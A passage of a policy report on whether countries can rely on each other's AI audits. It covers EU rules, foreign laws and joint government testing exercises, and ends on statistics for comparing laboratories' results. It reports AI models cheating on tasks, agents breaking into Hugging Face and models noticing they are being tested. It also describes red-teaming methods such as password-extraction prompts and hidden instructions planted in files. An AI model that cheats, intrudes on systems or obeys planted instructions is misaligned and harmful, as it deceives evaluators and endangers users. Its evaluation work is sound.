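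An exemption for older systems may matter even more. If the Munich firm puts its tool on the market before 2 December 2027, the high-risk rules will apply to it only after a significant change in its design. A private German employer could therefore keep buying the tool for years without a declaration of conformity. How long this lasts will depend on what counts as a significant change, since software firms update their products often. The exemption spares companies from redesigning products that may work well, but it also rewards them for launching before the deadline and leaves foreign authorities with even less usable evidence.

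### Evaluators of frontier models can come from anywhere

The rules for general-purpose models are more open to foreign auditors. The AI Act requires developers of the models with the greatest potential for large-scale harm to evaluate them and test them with simulated attacks, but it does not require an outside evaluator. The Commission published a Code of Practice in July 2025, and developers that sign its chapter on safety and security promise to have independent external evaluators test their models for the most serious risks. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed the whole Code, xAI signed only that chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

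A developer can skip the outside evaluation in two cases. The first is when the model is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as one that has already gone through a full assessment. The developer would have to show, for example, that the new model is no more capable on relevant tests. The second is when the developer looked early for a qualified evaluator, perhaps through a public call, and found none. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

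Both exceptions are reasonable in a field with few evaluators, but a developer could abuse them because it makes the first comparison itself and could offer terms so poor that no good evaluator applies. The AI Office can question these decisions, and since August 2026 it has been able to fine developers that break the Act's rules on general-purpose models.

To qualify, an evaluator needs expertise in the risk, experience in testing models and adequate information security, and must agree to protect confidential information. The Code does not require it to be accredited or based in the EU, so the American organisation METR or the British organisation Apollo Research could qualify. This is the clearest way for a foreign audit of a frontier model to count under EU law.

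The AI Office still decides what the evidence means, and it can reject the reasoning in METR's report and order its own evaluation. In terms of the four degrees of cooperation, the Office accepts foreign evidence but not foreign conclusions. Signing the Code does not settle whether a developer complies. Under the 2026 regulation, such codes have limited legal effect and create no presumption of compliance, although developers may rely on a code that the Commission has found adequate.

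An accredited American laboratory cannot certify an emotion-recognition system for a shop, even though an American organisation with no licence can supply safety evidence on one of the world's most powerful models. The EU controls who may issue certificates because a certificate lets a product onto the market. An evaluation only informs an authority, which then makes its own decision.

### The certificate that does travel

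Companies already routinely use ISO/IEC 42001 certificates across borders. The standard, published in December 2023, requires a company to set policies for AI, assign responsibility, assess risks and effects on people, and correct its own failures. A certifier checks that the company does these things. In January 2025, for example, Anthropic announced that it had obtained a certificate from Schellman, an American firm accredited by the American body ANAB.

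A German customer has good reason to take that certificate seriously, since the accreditors' worldwide arrangement covers certifiers of management systems in general. A newer standard, ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, adds requirements for certifiers that audit companies against ISO/IEC 42001, including what their auditors must know about AI. These certifiers must also follow the older rules for all management systems, which forbid them to certify a system soon after advising the company on it. Together, these standards serve the same purpose for certifiers of AI management as the FDA's 78 indicators did for medicine inspectors, though the authorities that might rely on the result observe much less directly.

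None of this obliges a German regulator to accept the certificate, and the certificate is weak evidence about a model's safety. The company decides which parts of its business the certificate covers and how much risk it will tolerate. The auditor may check a sample of test records, but does not measure whether the model can help someone build a weapon.

The certificate is easy to recognise across borders partly because it covers so little. Certifiers in Ohio and Bavaria can agree on whether a company holds regular management reviews, but they would find it much harder to agree on whether a model is safe. An authority in Nairobi could sensibly use the certificate to decide which companies to examine first, then ask for test results before trusting any particular tool.

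### Laws outside the EU

The American, Korean, Chinese and Singaporean approaches differ more in how much they trust companies than in how they treat foreign auditors.

| Law or scheme | What it asks for | Does foreign audit evidence count? |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Large frontier developers publish their approach to catastrophic risk and say how far outside evaluators took part | Yes, as something the developer reports; the state does not approve the result |
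| New York, RAISE Act | Broadly similar disclosures, due to begin in January 2027 | Much as in California |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | Developers of the largest models manage risks and report the results; certification of other important systems is voluntary | A developer can cite it, but the Act sets out no procedure for recognising foreign certificates |
| China, filing rules | Providers assess and file many public generative AI services before launch | Not as a substitute for the Chinese procedure |
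| Singapore, AI Verify | Companies test their systems voluntarily against a common framework | Yes, but no legal approval follows |

The main duties in California's SB 53 apply to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that train models with very large amounts of computing power. These developers must describe how they use third parties to assess risks and safeguards, but the third parties need no licence and may come from any country. For incident reporting, the state may accept compliance with equivalent federal rules. The law has no similar provision for foreign rules, so a developer cannot meet California's requirement by reporting an incident to EU regulators.

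Singer, Ziosi and colleagues note that SB 53 has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. They expect many governments to want evidence of proper safety testing before they allow a model's release. California's published reports could supply some of that evidence. Officials in other countries, such as Kenya, can read the reports without a treaty, but those officials see only what the developer chose to publish. The yearly audits that Illinois will require from 2028 should be more informative, if enough of their content becomes public.

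Under South Korea's Act, in force since January 2026, companies that offer "high-impact" AI, such as systems used in hiring or medicine, are supposed to try to obtain certification in advance. Public bodies are supposed to favour certified products when they buy. A foreign certificate might therefore have commercial value in Korea if officials chose to treat it as equal to a Korean one. Large foreign providers must appoint a representative in the country, whom the Korean authorities can ask for test records, but the authorities do not have to trust those records.

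China has the most exact test. Under a 2024 technical document that later became the basis of a national standard, providers must build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. In a sample of at least 1,000, at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a set of harmless ones. Providers may run these tests themselves or hire someone else to do so, and local officials may then test the service too.

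Numbers like these would make a foreign laboratory's results easy to compare. But the risks in the Chinese document include content that violates "core socialist values", and a German authority would not want a model to pass that part of the test. Even accurate results from an American laboratory on that part would be of no use to either government, since China would insist on its own procedure and Germany would not need the result. Cooperation might be possible on narrower parts of the test that both countries want, such as resistance to fraud or leaks of personal data.

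Singapore has done more than the others to align frameworks from different countries. Its government launched AI Verify in 2022, which combines software tests of properties such as fairness and robustness with a checklist about how a company manages its system. Singapore and the American standards agency NIST then published a "crosswalk", a table that matches the items in AI Verify to those in NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework. A company that has completed AI Verify's questions on human oversight can use the table to see which NIST items it has largely covered.

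The crosswalk can save a company from writing the same document twice, and it costs very little. But it compares questions, not the quality of the answers, so two companies could fill in the same row, one after months of testing and the other after a short meeting. AI Verify also sets no general pass mark, so neither government could treat a completed checklist as approval. In 2025 Singapore paired companies that use generative AI with specialist testing firms, including foreign ones, to try out tests on real applications. This gave officials evidence of how the testers work, which they would need before recognising any tester.

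### What the 24-country study measured

In its November 2026 study, the World Internet Conference found relatively stable arrangements for recognition, dispute resolution and cross-border enforcement in fewer than 30% of 24 countries, or at most seven. This combined indicator is a poor guide to recognition because of how the researchers built it.

The researchers searched public sources for 130 facts about each country and recorded a "yes" or "no" for each. They covered laws and institutions as of 31 August 2026, and actions such as investigations since January 2024. They grouped the facts into 22 indicators and gave each country one of five grades on each indicator, from S (highest) to D. Grades S and A count as "relatively stable". A "no" means only that the researchers found no evidence, so countries that publish little may look worse than they are.

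The recognition indicator is based on six facts. One is whether the national accreditation body belongs to the general recognition arrangements of IAF or ILAC, which a country can join without having examined an AI system. The other five concern regulatory cooperation on AI, complaints, joint investigations, rulings on foreign AI providers, and rules on market access.

A country needs all six to earn an S. To earn an A, it needs joint investigations and rulings on foreign providers, plus either a way to handle cross-border complaints or rules on market access. It can therefore earn an A without recognising any foreign certificates. A government that fines many foreign AI companies might score better than one that accepts good foreign tests.

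The indicator mostly measures whether authorities can act against a provider in another country, which is still useful to know. A government that relies on a foreign audit needs that ability if the audit turns out to be wrong. To find out who recognises foreign AI audits, researchers would have to ask which regulators have a written rule for accepting them and how often they have used it. They would also need a wider sample, since the 24 countries did not include Kenya.

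### Is the EU building a barrier or a standard?

American critics see the EU's rules as an obstacle to trade. Meta, for example, complained that the Code of Practice created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. The critics' strongest argument about recognition concerns companies that already have an international certificate. WTO rules generally require members to base their technical requirements on international standards where suitable ones exist. Europe is writing its own standards for the AI Act, so a company with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate may have to show much the same things again in a different form. If its product needs a notified body, it must also pay one established in the EU, however good its assessor at home is.

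The EU has a reasonable case for not using ISO/IEC 42001 as a basis for the AI Act. The standard lets a company manage AI in line with its own aims, so it does not address the Act's purpose, which is to protect the people whom the system affects. The requirement to use an EU body is harder to defend when a foreign one is equally competent, but Article 39 allows the foreign body to do the assessment if the two governments agree.

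Supporters also argue that recognition needs a common standard, and that somebody has to write the first one. The marine equipment agreement, which rested on shared rules, supports their argument. The AI Act at least gives foreign governments specific rules to compare with their own, including requirements for assessors and a list of their fields of competence. Korea's law already uses a similar category for important AI systems, though this falls far short of sharing a test.

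Both arguments go beyond what the law has delivered so far. Most high-risk uses in Annex III need no outside assessment, which weakens both the complaint about foreign assessors and the hope that the Act will produce audits for other countries to recognise. A self-declaration from a firm in Munich gives a Kenyan authority little more than the firm's word. The standards will matter more than the Act. They could become the common basis that recognition needs if they contain tests that a laboratory outside Europe can run and repeat, and if Europe lets outsiders help revise them. The critics will have the better case if the standards mostly describe European paperwork.

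The EU could test its intentions before the rules on products begin in August 2028 by negotiating a small agreement on one kind of product, such as AI that reads medical scans, with a country whose device regulators it already knows well. Australia would be a plausible partner because it already takes part in the shared audits of device manufacturers.

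## What happened when governments tested the same models together?

American and European medicine inspectors came to rely on each other after years of watching each other work. Governments have begun something similar for AI through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network). Between November 2024 and July 2025, its members ran three joint exercises to try out testing methods. They did not use the exercises to approve or reject models.

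### Who belongs to the Network

The members are government bodies from Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China and India are not members. The group first met in San Francisco in November 2024, as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. According to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, it took its present name in December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, and the UK became coordinator.

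The United States founded the Network but took part in only the first exercise. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) says that the agency's standards centre, CAISI, wants membership to produce technical practices that promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". CAISI also promises to keep advocating for US interests. British ministers talk more about building public trust in AI. These aims are easy to reconcile when members are discussing how to score a maths test, but they could conflict if a joint test made an American model look dangerous.

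| | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members taking part | US, UK and Singapore, with advice from others | All except the US | All except the US |
| Models tested | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B | Unnamed, in two pairs |
| Subject | Maths, reading and performance in 14 languages | Safeguards in 10 languages | Agents: fraud and data leaks in 9 languages, and hacking |
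| Size | Three public benchmarks | Up to 699 prompts per language | 156 tasks per language, and 119 hacking tasks with ten attempts at each |
| Who graded | Software | People and one AI judge | People and two AI judges; software for hacking |

### One model, three scores

In the first exercise, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta. They used GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and SQuAD2.0, a reading test in which some questions can't be answered from the passage. The American institute also ran MMMLU, a test in fourteen languages. The institutes knew the first two benchmarks were probably too easy to reveal anything new about the model. They mainly wanted to see whether they would get the same results.

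The governments' scores differed at first. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* reports that Singapore measured 89.9% on GSM8K and the United States 96.4%, even though the Singaporean, American and British teams all gave the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. The teams exchanged code, read the model's answers together, and traced the gap to how the software picked the final answer out of the model's text and to limits on how much the model could write. After they fixed this, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%. The British score was 94.8%.

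The three governments deliberately tested the model differently on SQuAD2.0. Britain and Singapore gave it basic instructions, while the United States spent more time on detailed ones and asked for step-by-step reasoning. On a scale of 0 to 100, the model scored 73.3 in the British test, 77.5 in Singapore's and 82.7 in the American one. The American test came closer to measuring the model at its best, while the other two measured something more like ordinary use. If a regulator had set the pass mark at 80, the model would have passed only the American test.

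On MMMLU, the model did better in English than in any other language and much worse in Swahili and Yoruba. The Americans had written the worked examples in English for every language, which may have widened the gap. This gave the Network a reason to involve native speakers in the next exercise. The institutes also discussed writing down their methods before testing, so they would not have to look for differences afterwards.

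### Ten languages

Singapore led the second exercise, which tested whether safeguards hold in languages other than English. The full English set had 699 prompts. Of these, 251 were designed to trick the model into ignoring its instructions, for example by revealing a password. The rest concerned privacy, intellectual property, and violent and non-violent crime. The institutes produced more than 6,000 translated prompts across Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu, although some languages received only part of the set.

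*Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how Singapore gave the prompts to two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, and had a third model judge the answers. Human graders at the participating institutes then checked the answers in their own languages. If the humans and the AI judge disagreed, the human verdict counted.

The graders found 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable on average, and 73.7% of the other's. Safeguards were slightly weaker in most other languages than in English, but every language was within about 10 to 15 percentage points of English. The models did worst against attempts to trick them. In Japan's own tests, these attempts succeeded against one model 63.7% of the time in Japanese, compared with 26.3% in English. On privacy, however, English scored about 8 points below the best other language for one model and 14 points below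 for the other.

The Swahili results are the most relevant to the applicant in Nairobi. The two models differed by up to 31 percentage points in some categories, so a Kenyan authority could not use a Swahili test of one model to infer how another behaves. Both models sometimes replied in English or a mix of languages, repeated the question, or answered a different one. Some answers contained a warning followed by part of the harmful information.

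### Where the AI judge went wrong

Human grading is slow, so evaluators would like to leave most of it to an AI judge. In the second exercise, the judge disagreed with the humans in more than 5% of cases in six of the ten languages. The rate was 18.9% in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin. These figures seem to include disagreements about whether the model had refused as well as whether its answer was acceptable. In French, the overall rate was 8.3%, but the French institute found disagreement about acceptability in only 3% of cases.

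An AI judge can disagree with human graders only rarely and still miss many bad answers. Japan published a full breakdown for 400 prompts on crime, privacy and intellectual property, each given to both models. The human graders rejected 111 of the 800 answers, and the AI judge accepted 59 of those 111. The judge never rejected an answer that the humans had accepted. It therefore agreed with them about acceptability in 93% of cases but missed more than half of the bad answers. An auditor who reported only the 93% would give a foreign authority far too much confidence in the judge.

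Many of the answers that the judge missed began with a warning and then gave harmful information. In one French test, the model had to keep the password "Delta012" secret. It replied that it could not reveal the password but could confirm that it was not "Delta012", and the judge wrongly concluded that the model had kept the secret.

The human graders were an imperfect standard too. Four Korean graders often disagreed, and some changed their minds when they saw the same answer again. One native speaker graded all the Telugu answers. Graders could also see the AI judge's verdict while they worked, which may have influenced them.

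Some disagreements stemmed more from law than from language. Some prompts tested whether a model would infringe copyright by asking for the text of T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, but a Canadian grader pointed out that the copyright had already expired in Canada. Two institutes could agree on what an answer said and still grade it differently, because providing the text was lawful in one country and not in the other. The grading rules would have to specify which country's law applies, since better translation would not resolve the disagreement.

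The exercise could not establish whether Mistral or Gemma was safer to use. Vij and colleagues named the two models but did not say which results belonged to which, and most results came from a single run. The prompts covered only five kinds of harm. A German authority could still learn from the exercise how to test a model in several languages.

### Agents that can act

The third exercise, published in July 2025, moved from chatbots to agents, which can use software tools to carry out a task. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Singapore led one part, which tested whether agents would commit fraud or leak sensitive information, and the UK led the other, which tested their hacking ability.

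For the first part, the institutes prepared 156 tasks in each of nine languages. They added Hindi and dropped Cantonese and Malay. Some tasks openly asked the agent to do something harmful, such as find a fake passport. Others were innocent requests that led the agent to a file or web page containing a hidden malicious instruction. In the rest, the agent could cause harm through carelessness, for example by posting a list of messages without noticing that one contained a password. The tools were simulated, so no real money or data was at risk.

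Using what they had learned from the second exercise, the institutes kept the AI judges' verdicts out of the graders' main worksheet and used two AI judges instead of one. Graders examined everything the agent did, including its reasoning and tool use, because an agent can do something dangerous before giving a harmless answer. They also recorded whether the agent had invented facts, contradicted itself or switched language.

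One agent passed 46% of tasks on average and the other 23%. Across languages, the first agent's pass rate ranged from about 33% to 57%, and the second's from about 14% to 35%. These rates are far lower than those for chatbots in the second exercise, but the models and tasks were different. Overall, the agents did slightly better in English, mainly because the first agent did well in it.

The AI judges were less reliable when grading agents. One disagreed with the human graders in about 23% of cases and the other in about 28%, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International joint testing exercise*. Disagreement was highest in Telugu, Hindi and Swahili. The judges were usually too lenient. In one case, the agent had to move money from stolen accounts into a personal one, and both judges classified the task as harmless. In Mandarin, however, both were stricter than the humans.

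Test results sometimes reflected an agent's ability rather than its safety. In English, about 30% of the harmless tasks failed because the agent could not carry them out. One agent did better in Farsi than in English on tasks about sensitive information, but Canada's graders suspected that it was worse at following malicious instructions in Farsi. They expected it to become less safe in Farsi as its command of the language improved. For a foreign authority, this means that a reassuring result may become outdated sooner in a language the model handles badly than in English.

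Some agents also noticed that the tools were simulated. One created a false identity as instructed, then advised the user to use such simulations responsibly. It is hard to know whether that agent would have done the same with a real government form. The institutes concluded that future tests need more realistic tools. Local knowledge can help make tests realistic. Kenya wrote ten fraud tasks, and the Hindi version replaced their references to the Kenyan payment service M-Pesa with an Indian equivalent.

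### Hacking tests with broken equipment

For the hacking part, the UK, the EU's AI Office and Australia tested two open models on two benchmarks, Cybench, with 40 professional-level challenges, and Intercode, with 79 easier ones. In each challenge, the agent had to find a hidden piece of text by breaking into a system or solving a puzzle. The institutes first checked that their set-ups matched, then divided up the work of varying one setting at a time.

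The choice of benchmark mattered most. With the standard instructions, the models succeeded in about 57% and 68% of attempts on Intercode, but only about 8% and 11% on Cybench. Two auditors using different benchmarks could therefore both measure "hacking ability" correctly and leave their readers with opposite impressions. Changing the instructions or removing one of the agent's tools made little difference to success. When a tool was missing, the agents often did the same work with another.

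Doubling the agents' budget from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes) also made almost no difference. One model often used up its budget repeating the same failed idea, while the other tended to give up early. More capable models might make better use of a larger budget, so testers should check the 2.5 million figure before reusing it.

Faults in the test equipment were more worrying. A keyword search found signs of them in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's. In one challenge, the instructions gave the wrong name for a file, which caused four of ten attempts to fail. An agent could still solve most of the affected challenges by another route, but the faults probably made the models look less capable than they were. In a test for dangerous abilities, underestimating a model is the more serious error because it makes the model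 look safer than it is.

The nine governments' report misstates one of its own results. Its detailed analysis finds that Model E did worse at a higher "temperature" setting, which makes answers more random, but its list of main findings attributes the decline to Model F. UK AISI's summary repeats the mistake. It would be easy to correct, but it would mislead testers who used the summary to choose settings.

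*Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), from the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, stresses that the exercise was meant to improve methods, not to rank models. The Network does not appear to have published a fourth exercise.

### From trials to written guidance

In February 2026, after the third exercise, the Network published eight areas of consensus among its members, listed in UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. Most are sensible and unsurprising. Evaluators should decide what they want to learn before they start, describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the test, and check the results for faults. They should also state how uncertain the results are, consider different languages and cultures, and write their main findings so that non-specialists can understand them.

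Members left five questions open: whether every test should start from a theory of how a model might cause harm, what evaluators should do first when money is short, how much to publish, how flexible a standard report template should be, and how to test a complete system instead of the model inside it. A foreign authority that wants to rely on an audit of the Munich hiring tool needs answers to nearly all of them.

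Three members have since proposed partial answers, which do not commit the other members. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises them. Singapore recommends testing a system in conditions close to its real use. Canada favours openness about methods but would withhold details that could help someone build a weapon or defeat a safeguard. France suggests that evaluators short of money begin by asking which decision the test is for and what result would change it.

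In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed its first guidance document, *Best Practice*. It covers automated evaluation of language models, in which software or another model grades the answers, and builds on earlier guidance from NIST. It is meant for third-party evaluators, especially new ones.

Suppose a laboratory in Nairobi wants to test whether the Californian model understands job applications in Swahili. Under the guidance, it would first write down why it is testing and exactly what it means by "understands". It might care most about not missing strong candidates, or about not recommending weak ones, which require different measures. Next it would look for an existing benchmark and read some of the questions to check that they are neither too easy nor too hard. It would also consider whether the answers might have been in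 the model's training data.

The laboratory would then design the test. The guidance says evaluators should always use the same scoring rules for every model they compare, but need not use the same instructions. To find out what each model can do at its best, they may have to write different instructions for each. This is a good answer to the SQuAD2.0 problem, provided the report states which kind of test it was.

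The laboratory would have to experiment to find the best instructions, and it could easily end up with ones that work only on the questions it has practised on. The guidance therefore recommends dividing the questions into three sets: a handful for first attempts, 70–80% for refining the test, and 20–30% for the final score. With 200 questions, the final score would depend on only 40 to 60 of them. The percentages are a rule of thumb, and the number of questions matters more, according to the guidance, but a small laboratory may struggle to find enough good questions in Swahili.

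Before the full test, the laboratory would do a small trial run and keep complete records, including the exact version of the model and of the test code. Afterwards it would read some of the answers, particularly the failures. It would check an AI judge against human graders on a sample, and look for signs that the model had cheated or realised it was being tested. It should also find out whether the company hosting the model was running a weaker version of it. The 2024 pilot would have gone more smoothly if the three institutes had followed these steps.

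The guidance leaves out much of what authorities most want to know. It does not cover tests of safeguards, of how a model tends to behave, or of whether it helps a person do something dangerous. It also doesn't explain how to interpret results, so each country must still decide what score is good enough. It excludes agents too, although many of its steps would apply to them. The guidance appeared shortly before or after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, when the Network's best advice on agents was still a year-old list of lessons from the third exercise. Members plan to work on agents next.

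### Work between pairs of countries

Pairs of governments have gone further than the Network by testing named models before release. The US and UK institutes agreed to work together in April 2024, and later that year they published tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Each institute ran its own tests, covering biology, hacking and software development, and they shared their findings. The US institute found, for example, that o1 solved 45% of the challenges in Cybench, compared with 35% for the best earlier model it had tested.

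These results were more useful to an outside authority than the Network's, since they named the model and concerned dangerous abilities. But the institutes had limited time and called the results preliminary. The institutes also mostly divided the work instead of repeating each other's tests. The exercise therefore showed that two governments could share access and findings, but not that they would measure the same thing. Cooperation on methods has continued, and the Network recommends in its guidance a paper the two institutes co-wrote on analysing test records. Joint testing is more fragile because it depends on both governments having access, and the US has since requested that models be withheld from the UK.

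The UK and Canada renewed their partnership in October 2026. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) promises regular exchanges about frontier models and evaluation methods, and the sharing of sensitive reports through the Five Eyes intelligence alliance where appropriate. The two governments have agreed only to explore "coordinated evaluation activities". They also plan to work on compatible standards "to enable recognition" of good security practices, but this wording does not commit them to recognising each other's test results.

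The partners are also exploring staff exchanges, which may be more valuable than they sound. A British evaluator who spends six months at the Canadian institute would learn things that published scores cannot show, such as how carefully its staff check their equipment and how they handle an awkward result.

### Does it matter that the Network binds nobody?

The Network has no power over its members or over developers. No member has promised to accept another's results, act on them or join the next exercise. A developer whose model does badly faces no penalty, nor any damage to its reputation when the results are anonymous. Of the four degrees of cooperation, the Network has reached shared methods and joint testing, but not the acceptance of foreign evidence. A sceptic could fairly question whether the applicant in Nairobi has gained anything from it.

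The best reply is that governments need to learn how to produce comparable results before they can sensibly promise to accept each other's. If Germany had agreed in 2024 to accept Singapore's first GSM8K score, it would have accepted a number that was off by six percentage points because of a software error. The EU–US agreement on medicine factories stalled because this groundwork was missing. Anonymity may also make institutes more willing to admit mistakes, since no company's reputation depends on the result. And Kenya has gained practical experience, as its staff have graded AI systems in Swahili alongside colleagues from much larger institutes.

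This reply was stronger in 2024 than it is now. In the pilot, three institutes separately measured the same thing and compared their results. In later exercises, the institutes mostly divided the work. Singapore ran the language tests, and each institute graded the languages its staff knew. They checked some of the work. For example, Japan and Australia repeated tests in Japanese and Mandarin, and three countries reviewed Singapore's grading in English. Dividing the work was reasonable because native speakers were scarce, but it left little evidence about whether two institutes would reach the same verdict on an agent. More than sixteen months have passed since the last published exercise, and the models have changed a great deal.

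The Network could answer its critics without a treaty. Two or three institutes could agree on a method in writing, test the same version of a named model separately, and publish their first results before they start looking for errors. They could also agree beforehand how closely their results must match before they rely on each other's next test of the same kind. This arrangement would cover only one narrow test at first.

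## When do two test results agree?

To decide in advance how closely their results must match, two institutes need to know how much careful teams' results usually differ. Gaps of ten percentage points on the same model are common. Part of the gap is chance, which statistics can allow for, and part comes from each team's decisions in setting up the test.

### Why careful teams get different scores

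An agent's score depends heavily on its scaffold, the software that gives a model tools and lets it work through a task in steps. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) compared scaffolds on a set of tasks for AI assistants and found that changing only the scaffold could move one model's accuracy by 28 points. According to *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of one set of programming tasks with a standard scaffold and 55.4% with Anthropic's Claude Code.

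Adding tasks does little to fix this. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) analysed 22 agent benchmarks and estimated how well each would preserve its ranking under new conditions, on a scale from 0 to 1. Rankings of complete systems (a particular model in a particular scaffold) scored at least 0.94. Rankings of the models alone scored between 0.15 and 0.84, and even unlimited similar tasks would have raised those figures by no more than about 0.1. A German authority can therefore learn from an American score mainly how the Californian model performs in the American laboratory's scaffold, which the Munich firm probably doesn't use.

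The authority also cannot apply a standard correction, because the same scaffold can affect models differently. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) ran about 60,000 safety tests on six models. One scaffold, which splits a question among several copies of the model and combines their answers, lowered the average safety score by 7.3 points. It often dropped the multiple-choice options when it split the question. On a test of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), the same scaffold made Claude Opus 4.6 worse by 16.8 points and Llama 4 better by 18.8. Two other scaffolds barely changed the average safety score.

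The form of the question mattered more than those two scaffolds. Gringras found gaps of about 5 to 20 points on most benchmarks between multiple-choice and open-ended versions of the same questions, although the two versions also used different grading methods. Small changes of wording usually matter less. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) compared four wordings of the prompt on a general-knowledge test, and average scores stayed between 83.9% and 85.3%. A fifth wording left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and the software cut off many of the longer answers that resulted. If Messing had marked the cut-off answers as wrong, prompts' share of the uncertainty would have risen from about 3% to 70%.

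For safety tests, the grader may be the most important choice. Messing traced 44% of the uncertainty in one safety benchmark to differences between three AI judges, and less than 0.5% to the wording of the prompt. The judge's instructions also matter. In one *AgentJudgeBench* (2026) experiment, replacing a detailed scoring guide with a single sentence reduced a judge's agreement with the correct verdicts by 4.8 to 6.5 points, though the effect differed for another pair of models. Gringras calculated that using a simple keyword search for refusals instead of an AI judge would have created, reversed or exaggerated four of five exploratory findings.

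Models also choose their words partly at random. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026), researchers repeatedly asked models for new uses for plastic bottles. Between 11% and 34% of the variation was between answers the same model gave to the same prompt. Testers can reduce this randomness by lowering the "temperature" setting, but Messing cites a 2025 study in which accuracy still varied at a temperature of zero, with a standard deviation of up to nine points.

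The number of attempts can change a score even more. Suppose a model succeeds in 15% of independent attempts. A team that allows five attempts per task and counts any success would report 56%. Developers can also exploit luck by testing many variants and publishing the best. Meta privately tried 27 variants of Llama 4 on a popular leaderboard before launch. Messing estimates that this many tries could add 56 rating points, enough to overtake a close rival, if one AI judge with one prompt did the scoring. Averaging over three judges and five prompts would cut the gain to 32 points.

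Language can matter as much as any of these choices, as the Network's second exercise showed. Results can also differ because a product changes while its name stays the same. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) describes a leaderboard where one scaffold appears three times with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solving 198, 277 and 314 of 500 tasks on different dates. New versions of a model can differ just as much. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two Claude models a task that tempted them to cheat. Fable 5.1 cheated in 57% of runs and Fable 5.2 in 34%.

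Finally, some teams work harder than others to draw out what a model can do. On the harder tasks, the most capable Anthropic model gained the most from a good scaffold, although Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on one. A hurried tester may therefore underestimate the strongest models most, and these are the models for which an underestimate is most dangerous.

### A score from laboratory science

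Physical laboratories have a routine way to check whether their results agree, called proficiency testing. An organiser gives several laboratories the same thing to measure and compares their answers. IUPAC, the international chemistry union, describes the method as widespread in chemical analysis. In 2026 Spain's aerospace institute, INTA, organised a comparison using a single calibration instrument worth about €10,000.

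The organiser usually compares each laboratory with a reference value. Eurachem's *Understanding PT performance assessment*, a leaflet from a European network of analytical laboratories, explains that the organiser can set this value independently or derive it from the participants' results. Nobody knows a commercial model's true rate of harmful behaviour, so two AI laboratories would have to compare their results with each other, or test a model in which researchers had planted a known flaw. The score for a direct comparison is:

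E = |a − b| / √(Ua² + Ub²)

Here a and b are the two results, and Ua and Ub are their uncertainties. Each uncertainty is twice the standard error, which measures how much a result would typically vary if the laboratory repeated the test with fresh tasks. If E is below 1, the laboratories agree within their uncertainties. If E is above 1, they disagree, because chance would produce a gap that large only about one time in twenty.

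Suppose laboratories A and B each give the Californian model 200 independent harmful tasks. The model succeeds in 30 of A's tasks (15%) and 48 of B's (24%). For a success rate p on n tasks, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), which gives 2.52 points for A and 3.02 for B. Doubling these gives uncertainties of 5.05 and 6.04 points, which combine to 7.87 as the square root of the sum of their squares. The 9-point gap is 1.14 times this combined uncertainty, so the results disagree.

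| | 200 tasks each | 100 tasks each |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory A | 15%, plus or minus 5.0 points | 15%, plus or minus 7.1 points |
| Laboratory B | 24%, plus or minus 6.0 points | 24%, plus or minus 8.5 points |
| E | 1.14 | 0.81 |
| Do they agree? | No | Yes |
| Verdict if the limit is 20% | A passes the model, B fails it | A passes the model, B fails it |

With half as many tasks, the same rates count as agreement. If each laboratory ran 20 tasks, and one found two harmful successes and the other six, E would be only 0.82. These results count as agreement only because the smaller tests are too imprecise to detect the difference, and the two laboratories still give opposite verdicts. A government that wanted an easy success could arrange a small joint test and announce that the results matched.

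A better rule would require the laboratories to show that their results are close. Gringras borrowed such a rule from clinical trials, in which researchers first decide how large a difference would be harmless, then collect enough data to rule out anything larger. If A and B chose five percentage points, each would need more than 500 tasks, even if both measured exactly 20%. They should also compare the 20% limit with the whole range of uncertainty. With 200 tasks, A's range runs from 10% to just over 20% and B's from 18% to 30%, so neither laboratory can be confident which side of the limit the model is on. If a model could pass only when its whole range was below 20%, both laboratories would withhold approval, A by a very narrow margin.

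### What the score leaves out

The calculation above accounts for chance in which tasks each laboratory used, but not for its choice of grader or prompt. When Messing included these, he found that the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% too small. If the same were true of A and B, E would fall from 1.14 to between 0.34 and 0.54, and the formula would no longer show a disagreement. Different graders might still be causing the gap between the two results. The laboratories could check this by exchanging the model's answers and grading each other's.

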